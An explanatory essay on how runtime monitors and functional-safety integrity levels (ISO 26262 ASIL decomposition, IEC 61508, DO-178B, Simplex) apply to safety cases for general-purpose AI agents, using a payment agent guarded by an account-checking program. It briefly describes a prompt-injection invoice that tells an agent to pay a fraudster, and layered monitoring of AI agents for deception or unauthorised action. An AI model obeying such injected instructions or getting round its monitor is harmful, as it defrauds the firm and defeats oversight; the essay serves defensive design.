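# Independent runtime monitors in safety cases for general-purpose AI systems

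## What safety cases, runtime monitors and integrity levels are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft for decades, and some AI developers have adopted the idea for general-purpose AI systems. These systems use models that can do many kinds of task, so nobody can list all their uses and hazards in advance. Nobody can verify them in the ordinary engineering sense either, because their behaviour comes from training on examples and their inner workings are largely opaque. One way to address this is to add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the AI system while it runs and can block, stop or replace its actions. The developer then argues in the safety case that the monitor keeps the combined system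 safe.

Functional safety is the field that deals with how much credit that argument deserves. IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical equipment, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Engineers in the field grade safety requirements by the risk at stake. Well before the current wave of AI, they also worked out how to use software of uncertain pedigree in critical systems by surrounding it with parts they trusted more.

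Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to manage its files, answer suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. The agent cannot access the bank or the mail server directly. It proposes an action, such as deleting a folder or paying a supplier £4,000, and a separate program checks the proposal before it takes effect. The agent is the monitored system and the program is the monitor.

### The parts of a safety case

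Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, take their definition of a safety case from a UK defence standard, which ties the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the argument as a series of steps, each of which establishes a parent claim from subclaims or evidence, up to a single claim at the top.

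For the firm, the top claim might be that the agent, working for this accounts office on this network, will not cause serious loss to the firm or to the people it deals with. No single test could support a claim that broad, so the author of the case splits it by hazard: money going to the wrong account, confidential files leaving the firm, records vanishing for good. Take the money. A subclaim might read that no payment goes to an account outside an approved list, and that none above £5,000 goes without a person's signature. The monitor enters the safety case here, and it brings subclaims of its own:

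- The rule is the right rule. The evidence would be a hazard analysis and a review by people who know how payment fraud works.
- The program carries out the rule. Code review, tests and perhaps a mathematical proof would support this.
- Nothing gets round the program. The firm would show that the bank accepts payment orders only from the monitor, and that the agent cannot edit the approved list.
- A refusal leaves the firm in a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. Somebody has to work out what happens when a payment does not go.

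The claim that the monitor enforces the right rule is the weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby separate verification, which an engineer can in principle do perfectly, from validation of the requirements, which depends on having thought of everything that matters. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Likewise, a flawless payment monitor will let a fraudulent payment through if the fraudster has already talked a clerk into adding an account to the approved list.

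A monitor also adds hazards. Rushby gives the example of an automatic fire suppression system in an aircraft's cargo hold. The system reduces the danger from fire, but engineers then have to ask how it might fail and what new dangers it introduces. Similarly, the payment monitor might block a genuine payment when a supplier is about to cut off the electricity.

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters: offshore oil after Piper Alpha, the railways after King's Cross and Clapham, and most recently high-rise housing after Grenfell Tower. The regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it meets them, on the theory that the operator knows its system best and that prescriptive rules lag behind fast-moving technology. Habli and colleagues favour the method but acknowledge that a safety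 case can decay into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. They also note that industries have mostly adopted the method because it looks sensible, and that critics point to a lack of robust evidence that it works as regulation.

Safety cases reached AI developers in 2024. That year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and Clymer and colleagues published a framework for such arguments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research agenda on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace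 this history in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and object that the AI field has adopted the term more than the method. In their account, AI safety cases tend to argue, once a model exists, that testers could find nothing wrong with it. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many.

The generality of the models causes a further mismatch. Most AI safety cases so far concern what a model can do, regardless of where it is used, while the older tradition deals with a system doing a known job. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose components can exceed the context-specific bounds of established assurance methods. The firm's agent fits neither tradition well. The office and the network are known, but whoever trained the model had neither in mind, and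 the agent could use an email account in many ways that nobody in the accounts office has thought of. A monitor is attractive largely because the firm may be able to describe which payments to allow even if it cannot describe everything the agent could do.

### What a monitor can watch and what it can do

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a design mistake. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. Suppose a fraudster sends the firm an invoice with a hidden line telling any AI reader to pay a new account. The fault is the weakness in the agent's training that makes it obey, the error is the payment order it drafts, and the failure occurs when the money leaves. The monitor acts after the agent drafts the order and before the transfer.

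Bloomfield and Rushby call this fault tolerance, and contrast it with fault avoidance, which means building a component so carefully that it contains few or no faults. They consider fault avoidance infeasible at present as the main strategy for AI components. But fault tolerance works only if someone has defined the safety requirement well enough for the monitor to detect errors.

In Rushby's account of aircraft monitors, a failure can be a malfunction, an unintended function or a loss of function, and loss is often the least serious. When a monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the output of the system it watches, which turns a possible malfunction into a loss of function. For the firm, an unpaid invoice is a nuisance, while money paid to a fraudster may be gone for good. Stopping the system helps only where the loss of function is tolerable, and even an accounts office cannot leave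 wages unpaid for long.

A monitor can watch a system's inputs and flag the doctored invoice before the agent reads it. It can watch outputs, such as the text of a reply to a supplier. It can also watch actions, such as an order to pay, delete or send, which is mainly what the firm's monitor does. A monitor with access to the model can watch its internal states, meaning patterns of activity inside the neural network, or the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

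The choice affects how the monitor can work. A short program can check whether an account number is on the approved list. A monitor that checks whether an email gives away a client's secret has to interpret the email, so it will probably need a trained model of its own. An assured monitor is one that engineers have built and verified by conventional means, and whose safety claim does not depend on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such a monitor is difficult to provide in many systems, because it must perceive its surroundings and perception now usually requires AI.

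OpenAI's internal monitoring relies heavily on trained models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describe its layers. Small classifiers called activation probes screen the model's internal activity, with some false alarms, and a random 5% of what they don't flag also goes on to further review. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

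When a monitor detects a problem, it can block the action, pause it until a person decides, replace it with a safer one, or alert somebody and let the work continue. These responses can support very different claims in a safety case. For its large training runs and internal coding traffic, OpenAI has the AI reviewer look at the end of each turn, and is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Such a check can stop an agent from going further, but in the firm's office the first payment would already have gone out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers. To support a claim that a harmful payment never happens, a monitor must act before the payment. Alerts can support only a weaker claim, that the harm stays small or that somebody can undo it.

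### Integrity levels, and why software has no failure rate to measure

An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously a developer must meet a safety requirement and show that it has. The risk determines the grade. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. Carmakers have their own version, ASIL A to D, and aviation has Design Assurance Levels (DAL) from E up to A. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Concepts and Requirements* that requirements at the top of the SIL scale are uncommon outside a few fields, such as railway signalling, where critical functions often have them.

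Aviation is the clearest example of how a grade follows from a risk. Safety analysts first ask what would happen if a function failed. A failure is catastrophic if the aircraft could not continue to fly and land safely, and regulators' guidance puts the tolerable rate of such a failure at about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, or one in a billion. One derivation of this figure, from Rushby, assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, then each aircraft has 100 such possible failures. For none of them to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The tolerable rates for the next two grades of severity are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. Software that could cause a catastrophic failure is Level A, software that could cause the next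 most severe kind is Level B, and so on.

DO-178B, the aviation software guideline that Rushby examined, sets a number of objectives for each level: 66 for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. (Its successor, DO-178C, has 71 objectives in all, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.) The objectives concern reviews, tests, documents, and the tracing of each requirement through to the code, and at every level some of them require people independent of the development team. They all relate to whether the software is correct, and even Level A does not require a measured failure rate below one in a billion. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because hazards are assigned tolerable rates while the levels require evidence of correctness, and the guideline contains no explanation of how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower failure rate.

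Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from physical faults such as wear. Nobody can predict when a particular part will break, but a manufacturer can measure how often thousands of identical parts break, and an engineer can then calculate a failure rate for the whole assembly. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or training, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. Typical triggers listed in the ILO Encyclopaedia include a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and incomplete or erroneous data entry by an operator. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. IEC 61508 covers both kinds of failure, but the numerical targets that Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce from it apply to random hardware failures. For SIL 4, the target is an average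 probability of failure on demand between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

Design mistakes have no comparable failure rate to look up. The rate would depend on which mistakes remain after the developer has corrected the known ones, and on how often the conditions that trigger them occur. Testing cannot establish a rate as low as one in a billion, because the trial would outlast the product. The standards therefore prescribe activities that make mistakes less likely to be introduced and more likely to be removed, with more activities where more is at stake. The stated aim of DO-178C, quoted in a NASA study of the reasoning behind it, is software with a suitable "level of confidence in safety". Rushby, drawing on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, resolves the conundrum by interpreting a higher level as a higher probability that the software contains no fault that could ever cause a safety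 failure.

The AI agent's failures are systematic too, even where they look random. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the agent may obey the doctored invoice on Monday and ignore the same invoice on Tuesday. The weakness came from training, not from a worn-out part, and a second copy of the agent would share it. Unlike flight software, the agent lacks the usual remedy. An engineer can trace the rule about approved accounts to particular lines of the monitor's code, but a neural network has no such lines. If an integrity level prescribes careful and reviewable development, it is hard to say what it would mean for the agent to have one.

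It is also unclear which level the firm's application would need. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale that matches weak assurance to a failure rate of 10⁻³, modest assurance to 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance to 10⁻⁹. They call these allocations speculative and conclude that the risks of AI applications need more analysis before anyone can place those applications on the scale.

### Three meanings of a reduced requirement

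The claim that a monitor "reduces the assurance requirement" can mean quite different things. Suppose the firm's analysts decide that the payment rule needs SIL 3.

They might mean that the requirement on the agent falls because the monitor meets it instead. For payments, the monitor has to meet SIL 3 and the agent has no particular level to meet. In the pure form of Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, a safety case takes no assurance "credit" for its AI components. The requirement is no less strict when it moves to the monitor, and the move is legitimate only if the agent cannot interfere with the monitor. Aviation imposes the same condition. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* explains that components may sit at different software levels if the developer can demonstrate the absence of interference. The move also applies only to what the monitor's rule covers, so a monitor that checks payments does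 not relax what the firm must show about email.

Or they might mean that the monitor's own level falls because two components share the requirement. Safety engineers call this decomposition. According to the chipmaker Microchip, IEC 61508 lets a developer combine two sufficiently independent elements, each good enough for SIL 2, into one that counts as SIL 3, but only once. If the agent is to share the requirement with the monitor, somebody must therefore show that the agent meets SIL 2 for payments, and on Bloomfield and Rushby's view of AI components, nobody can at present. Two different monitors could more plausibly share the requirement.

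The remaining possibility is that the monitor must still meet SIL 3, but doing so takes less work because the monitor is simple. As ordinary good practice, engineers try to separate the parts that deal with hazards from the parts that do the general work, so that the parts needing the highest assurance are as small as possible. Rushby expects that monitors can be simple enough for the usual methods, perhaps supported by formal proof, to give strong assurance.

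The confusion matters because a firm can mix the three in one argument. It might verify its payment checker cheaply because the checker is short, develop it only to SIL 2 by counting the agent as a second line of defence, and meanwhile set no requirements for the agent because the monitor is there. Each step resembles something in a standard, but together they leave a SIL 3 requirement dependent on a single SIL 2 program.

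Even people who distinguish between the meanings disagree about what a safety case for a general-purpose system should mainly rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective. They would trust the AI as little as possible and rely on guards that are simple and conventionally engineered wherever the task permits. Developers such as OpenAI combine several imperfect layers, some of them AI models, so that one may catch what another misses. Supporters of what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective would assure the AI system itself through its training, analysis and testing, and rely directly on its behaviour in the safety case.

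## How safety standards split an integrity level between two components

Carmakers have the most explicit rules for dividing a safety requirement between two components. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set these rules in ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, and first published them in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011).

The process begins with a hazard, such as a car's brakes not responding to the pedal. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues explain in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* that designers grade each hazard by its severity, how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well people could control it. The grade runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, or is QM (quality management) if a carmaker's ordinary quality controls are enough. The designers then write a safety goal, and every requirement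 they derive from it inherits its level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the level as a degree of rigour in work such as testing and documentation. Unless the designers can justify a different level, any component that could violate an ASIL D goal by itself is also assigned ASIL D.

### The permitted pairs

In decomposition, the developer replaces a single safety requirement with two, assigns them to two sufficiently independent components, and makes sure that each new requirement satisfies the original one by itself. The original requirement is then violated only if both components fail. Dividing a task between two components isn't enough. If one component reads the brake pedal and the other presses the pads, the car needs both to brake, so the failure of either violates the requirement.

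*ASILデコンポジション (2)* (sakurai, 2018), a post on a Japanese practitioner's blog, gives a small example. It starts from the requirement that a microcontroller must not switch on a certain function by mistake while the car is moving. It splits this into two redundant requirements with identical wording, one for the microcontroller and one for a simple circuit that cuts the signal whenever the car moves.

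ISO permits only certain pairs of levels:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the safety goal. A component at B(D) needs the development methods for level B, but a level D safety goal depends on it. A developer may always choose higher levels than the table gives. A developer may also split a requirement more than once, such as by splitting a C(D) requirement again into B(D) and A(D).

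Azevedo and colleagues reduce the table to a sum. They count QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the values of the two parts must add up to at least the value of the original level. The sum is convenient but has no basis in probability. The levels grade how rigorously a part is developed, so adding two of them doesn't produce a failure rate.

Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures, so a chip whose software has dropped to QM(D) still has to meet the hardware targets for D. Integration also stays at the original level, as a reader of sakurai's blog points out from a later clause of the standard. ISO generally excludes the part that selects or switches between channels from decomposition, because a fault there could defeat both channels. If switching a component off would not prevent the harm, the developer has to show that the redundant components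 will be available when needed.

If the two components are not sufficiently independent, both take the original level. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) applies the same rule to automated driving, where the components include perception and decision algorithms. Independence here means that neither component's failure can cause the other's, and that no shared cause can make both fail. Two copies of the same software are not normally independent enough, because they contain the same mistakes.

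### A motor that must not start

*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011), presented some months before ISO published the standard, applies these rules to one design. That design has much the same structure as a monitored AI agent.

A processor reads several sensors and decides when to start an electric motor. An undesired start is an ASIL D hazard, and the safe state is motor off. The sensors, the processor, the circuit that drives the motor, and the motor are all initially at ASIL D.

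The first reduction needs no second component. The motor turns only when it receives three precisely timed signals, which a broken driver circuit could not produce by accident. The driver and the motor therefore cannot violate the safety goal by themselves, so they drop to QM. Favaro and Piovesan stress that many engineers overlook this kind of reduction.

They then suppose that an undesired start is dangerous only above a certain speed, so they add a speed sensor and a check that keeps the motor off above that speed. This makes the car safer but, on its own, does not lower any component's integrity level, because the check runs on the same processor as everything else and that processor is still at D.

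The integrity level can be reduced only if the check is separate from the rest of the system. Separating them within the software leaves questions about the operating system, firmware and memory they share, so the design puts the check on its own chip, a programmable gate array. The chip is essentially a fixed set of logical states with no operating system. It has its own clock and power supply and costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. The chip is rated D(D), and the application software on the main processor drops to QM.

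Favaro and Piovesan also consider the other two pairs. Splitting the level into B and B would require two processors of similar ability and two differently designed sets of software, which they call prohibitively expensive. Splitting it into C and A would give C to the main processor and A to the safety chip. They admit that the reverse would be the intuitive choice, but a project may have to reuse an old safety chip, or the chip may be too simple for the more complex safety functions.

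Azevedo and colleagues would rank the pairs differently. For illustration, they assign costs of 0 for QM, 10 for A, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D, partly because anecdotal evidence suggests that cost rises most between B and C. On those figures, B with B costs 40, while C with A and D with QM each cost 50. But they warn that two components at the same level will probably differ in cost. The cheapest pair depends on what the components are, and especially on whether one of them is a neural network.

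### The function and its safety mechanism

One clause in Part 9 directly addresses splitting a requirement between a component that performs a function, which ISO calls the intended functionality, and one that monitors it, which ISO calls the safety mechanism. The safety mechanism should get the higher of the two integrity levels. According to an accompanying note, safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they protect.

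This is the closest the standard comes to addressing simple monitors. Simplicity is a reason to assign the higher level to the monitor, because a small component can meet it more easily, and the lower level to the complicated component. If the split is D and QM, the monitor stays at D however short its code is.

ISO words the clause as a recommendation and treats notes as guidance, so Favaro and Piovesan's C and A design could still be acceptable with a good justification. The clause also doesn't require the monitor to be simple. A large monitor would qualify for D(D) too, if someone could develop it to D.

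The intended function must still have its own safety requirement, which the developer implements at whatever level the split gives it. Sakurai takes QM to mean that no safety requirement on systematic failures remains for the microcontroller, so its maker can reuse ordinary software and avoid the cost of functional-safety development. ISO's wording seems slightly more demanding, because a requirement remains and a quality management system "can be sufficient" for meeting it. The same quality management can also support the argument that the two components are independent.

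D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in developing the standard, reported in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that some uses of the method in practice did not fully match the standard's intent. More recently, *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), which concerns the kind of neural network behind most language models, loosely describes decomposition as reducing "overall system safety requirements". Decomposition changes only the levels of particular components, and the requirement on the whole system stays at D.

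### The payment agent at QM and the monitor at D

ISO 26262 applies only to road vehicles, but the accounts office can use this method as an exercise. Suppose the firm's analysts assign the equivalent of ASIL D to the rule that payments go only to accounts on the approved list.

Developers first write the rule as two requirements: the agent must not order a payment to an unlisted account, and the monitor must not let such an order through. Meeting either requirement is enough to prevent the payment. The developers then assign QM(D) to the agent and D(D) to the monitor.

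Next they have to show that the two components are independent. The agent must have no way to edit the list, change the monitor's code or reach the bank by another route. If it has one, both components go back to D. This changes nothing for the monitor, but the agent now needs evidence that nobody can supply, so the design fails.

Finally, the firm must integrate and test the complete arrangement to level D. Whatever releases the order to the bank after the check also stays at level D. Since stopping every payment is not a safe state on payday, the firm needs another way to pay wages while the agent or monitor is not working.

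The evidence about the agent is modest. The firm writes down what the agent should do, configures it carefully, tests it and keeps records. It meets even this standard only loosely, because a supplier trained the model outside the firm's quality management. But if the agent performs badly, the result should be many blocked payments, and the claim that the money is safe rests on a short program that compares account numbers. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position that a safety case should take no credit for its AI components.

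The scheme works well for this one rule, but ISO requires developers to consider each safety requirement individually, and a general-purpose agent will have many. Suppose that leaking a client's file is also a D hazard, and the firm has no monitor that can reliably recognise a leak in an email. Azevedo and colleagues would call this a single-point failure because the agent can cause the harm by itself, so it keeps the full level for that hazard. Favaro and Piovesan add that a component takes the highest level of any function it performs. One unguarded D hazard therefore puts the agent back at D, however good the payment monitor is.

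The firm has two options. It could remove the agent's ability to send email outside the firm, so that the agent cannot leak files by email, much as the choice of motor ruled out an accidental start. Or it could build a monitor for emails and assign that monitor D(D). But a monitor that has to interpret prose probably needs a trained model, in which case the firm would be assigning the demanding level to the kind of component it was trying to avoid relying on.

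### Both at B

The other arrangement assigns B(D) to both the agent and the monitor. This lowers the monitor's level, but the monitor is the short program, where rigorous development took the least work, and the agent has to rise from QM to B.

The agent must still satisfy the original rule by itself and never order a payment to an unlisted account, even if an invoice contains a hidden instruction to do so. Only the required rigour of the supporting evidence falls, from level D to level B, and level B still requires a kind of evidence that the firm doesn't have.

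Part of the difficulty is that ISO 26262 assumes people write software from a specification. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in the car industry, concludes that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to machine-learned software units. The problem also arises outside the car industry. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report usually known as TR 5469, observes that data shapes a learned function more than any specification does. The verification problems it lists include the lack of a specification in advance, limited test coverage and drift over time.

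A reviewer can trace the payment rule to lines of the monitor's code, but not to anything inside the agent. The firm could send the agent 10,000 doctored invoices and find that it paid none of them. That would be useful evidence of how the agent handled those invoices, but the standard also requires evidence of how the developer specified, designed and verified the agent.

Updates make this worse. ISO/IEC warn that continuously improving a model undermines the evidence for its safety, because its behaviour moves away from what people tested. The supplier of the firm's model may replace it several times a year, while the account-checking program might not change for a decade.

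Some learned components might still reach B. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, December 2024) adapts ISO 26262 to AI components in cars. One of its steps is to refine the definition of the inputs that the component will face. A team might manage this for a pedestrian detector used only on certain roads in certain weather, but it is much harder for an agent that reads whatever a supplier or a fraudster writes.

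If the firm wants a lower level for its monitor, it would do better to leave the agent at QM(D) and split the D(D) requirement again between two monitors, each at B(D). One could be the firm's own program and the other a check at the bank. ISO allows repeated splitting, and the total is still 4 in Azevedo and colleagues' arithmetic. The firm would then need a second monitor of a different design and an argument that the two are independent. They would not be independent if both read the same list of approved accounts, because a clerk who added a fraudster's account to the list would defeat both.

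### Stricter versions elsewhere

IEC 61508, the parent standard, is stricter than ISO 26262 about combining components. It rates each element by its systematic capability, the highest integrity level for which the element's protection against systematic failures is adequate. The rule Microchip describes lets two SIL 2 elements count as one SIL 3 element, but it can be applied only once. ISO 26262 has no such limit, so a carmaker could in principle split D into two Bs, and each B into two As, and meet an ASIL D requirement with four components at A.

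The cap matters less to the firm than the fact that the agent would need to meet SIL 2 to contribute at all. If the agent doesn't meet SIL 2, the monitor must meet SIL 3 alone, which is essentially the same as the D and QM arrangement.

Aviation has a further restriction. Its guideline for developing aircraft systems, SAE's ARP4754A, works with functional failure sets. A functional failure set is a group of independent functions or items whose development errors would together produce a given aircraft failure. For a catastrophic failure, the developer can assign Level A to one member of the set, or Level B to two. Any other members can have lower levels, but none may fall below Level C. (A revised edition, ARP4754B, appeared in 2023.)

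For an AI component, aviation's rules differ greatly from ISO 26262, though Azevedo and colleagues call the difference slight. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker can pair an ASIL D monitor with a QM function. An aircraft developer who pairs a Level A monitor with an AI function must still bring that function up to Level C if the two failing together could be catastrophic, however good the monitor is. In DO-178B, Level C carried nearly as many objectives as Level A.

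### What the AI documents add

These levels were developed for electronic equipment with known functions in factories, cars and aircraft, not for general-purpose AI. As late as 2024, ISO/IEC wrote in TR 5469 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbade it.

TR 5469 covers the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and its material on architecture includes supervision functions that hold a system within safe limits. The report also classifies AI by technology class and usage level. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing methods, Class II only partly, and Class III not at all. The usage level depends on the AI's role in the system.

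A recent design shows how this sorting can benefit a monitor. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that supports operators by predicting how leaking hydrogen will spread. The designers place it at usage level D, which is unrelated to ASIL D. An independent emergency shutdown system, built on conventional logic, performs the safety function. Because the two systems are separate, the designers see no need for a conventional backup to the AI and think the model could even update itself while in use.

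Like the D and QM split, the hydrogen design gives the AI more freedom without placing more trust in it. It is an easier case than the accounts office, though, because the hydrogen model only advises people, while the firm's agent issues the orders that the monitor has to check. The agent's mistakes, and any fraud it falls for, therefore reach the monitor directly.

PAS 8800 covers AI both as the function and as the safety mechanism, so it allows for a monitor that is itself a trained model. But ISO concede that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for them to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. They instead offer principles for a project-specific assurance argument, so a developer who wants credit for a trained monitor has to argue for it. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, also centres on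 a safety case, so credit for a monitor again depends on the developer's argument.

Existing methods for catching errors seem to carry over to AI better than existing methods for avoiding them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviewed the error-detection mechanisms in ISO 26262, which include range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring. It found that they can generally work as well for machine-learned components as for programmed ones, though particular cases raise some different considerations. This supports putting a monitor beside the agent, but it doesn't help show that the agent itself meets integrity level B.

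ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a series called TS 22440. The proposal for its second part, ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. ISO/IEC intend that part to cover all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning, so language models are not excluded. But the series is for people who build safety-related systems with AI in their safety functions, which is a narrower subject than general-purpose agents, such as one with access to an office's email. Comments on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

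ISO 26262 is also under revision. The current decomposition rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018). BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), the British publication of the same text, has decomposition in the same clause as the 2011 edition, and has annexes on example architectures and on identifying dependent failures. ISO marked Part 9 for revision in July 2024 and closed comments on a second working draft in March 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, on software, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, are further along, and both are now draft international standards. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL said it did not expect the new edition before 2027 and listed AI among the topics the edition needed to cover.

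For now, a firm that applies the car industry's ASIL pairs to an AI agent also has to find its own way to assign the starting level. An ASIL depends partly on how well a driver or bystander could control the situation after a failure. When an agent pays invoices overnight, there may be nobody in the office to intervene.

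## The case for one simple, verified monitor

When a carmaker pairs a monitor at ASIL D with a function at QM, the monitor must meet the whole safety requirement. ISO permits this as one of several options. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further and consider a conventionally engineered, highly assured guard the most credible basis for making a system that contains AI dependable. They describe the aim as using AI safely rather than building "Safe AI".

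The argument starts from the limits of testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if all we know about a component is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need to run the component for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

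Engineers can avoid this problem with aircraft software by examining how it works. If they find good reason to think that few or no faults remain, a feasible amount of testing can support a much stronger prediction than the same testing would alone. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this well short of the understanding that assurance requires.

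A monitor reduces what the developer has to show. It checks only the situations that actually arise, so the developer has to show that the check is right and the response is safe, rather than that the agent will behave acceptably in every situation it could meet.

The monitor works regardless of why the agent misbehaves. A list of approved accounts stops a payment to a fraudster whether the agent misread the invoice, obeyed a hidden instruction or was trying to steal. The firm can also replace the agent's model without redoing the safety argument, as long as the new model cannot bypass the monitor.

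The approach suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Bloomfield and Rushby give as examples plans, schedules, program code and physical designs. If a proposed design passes an assured verification tool, it doesn't matter how the AI came up with it. But the tool has to be able to handle the proposal. An aerodynamic simulator built for ordinary aircraft might fail on one whose left and right sides have different shapes.

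### Two controllers and a switch

The basic mechanism comes from control engineering. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while the equipment was running.

A Simplex system has two controllers for the same equipment. The high-performance controller normally runs it and may be new, complicated or poorly understood. The high-assurance controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify. Switching logic monitors the state of the equipment and hands control to the high-assurance controller when necessary.

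The difficult part is timing the switch. If the logic waits until the equipment is in danger, the high-assurance controller may be unable to save it. Engineers therefore calculate a recoverable region, the set of states from which the high-assurance controller can always keep the equipment within its safety limits. The logic must switch early enough that nothing the high-performance controller does before the next check could take the equipment out of this region.

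Engineers must verify the high-assurance controller, the switching logic and the calculation of the recoverable region, along with the sensors and computing hardware these depend on. They don't need to show that the high-performance controller gives sensible commands, only that it cannot block the switch or use up the computing time the high-assurance controller needs.

ASTM, an American standards body, applied this idea, which engineers call runtime assurance, to unmanned aircraft in its 2017 standard F3269. The aircraft has a complex function, such as an AI pilot, and a safety monitor that compares the aircraft's behaviour with fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch gives control to a recovery function, which might level the wings, turn back or land. The developer verifies the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the data they use. The complex function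 can remain unverified, but only for hazards that the limits cover.

In automated driving, engineers use a similar pattern called doer/checker. The doer plans where the car should go, and the checker assesses whether each plan is safe enough to carry out. A checker that only rejects plans may leave a car on a motorway with no plan, so a version that Bloomfield and Rushby mention adds a fallback that can bring the car to a safe stop. The developer must verify the checker and the fallback, but can leave the doer unverified. The checker is harder to build than a monitor for altitude or airspeed, because it has to detect what is on the road.

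### An aircraft that must stay inside a fence

The clearest success case is an AI-piloted unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, the boundary of a certain block of airspace. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, a conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft is about to leave. They cite SAFEGUARD, a safety net for unmanned aircraft that Dill, Young and Hayhurst described in 2016.

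Suppose the aircraft has a maximum ground speed of 20 metres per second, and the guidance system can always slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. It then needs up to 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the aircraft's position every half second, the aircraft could travel another 10 metres before the next check. If the position reading could be wrong by up to 5 metres, the monitor has to intervene whenever the reading puts the aircraft within 65 metres of the fence.

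An engineer can verify every part of this calculation. The maximum speed comes from the motors and the permitted wind, the braking figure from physics and flight tests, and the position error from the navigation equipment. None of it depends on how the AI chooses a route or interprets its camera images.

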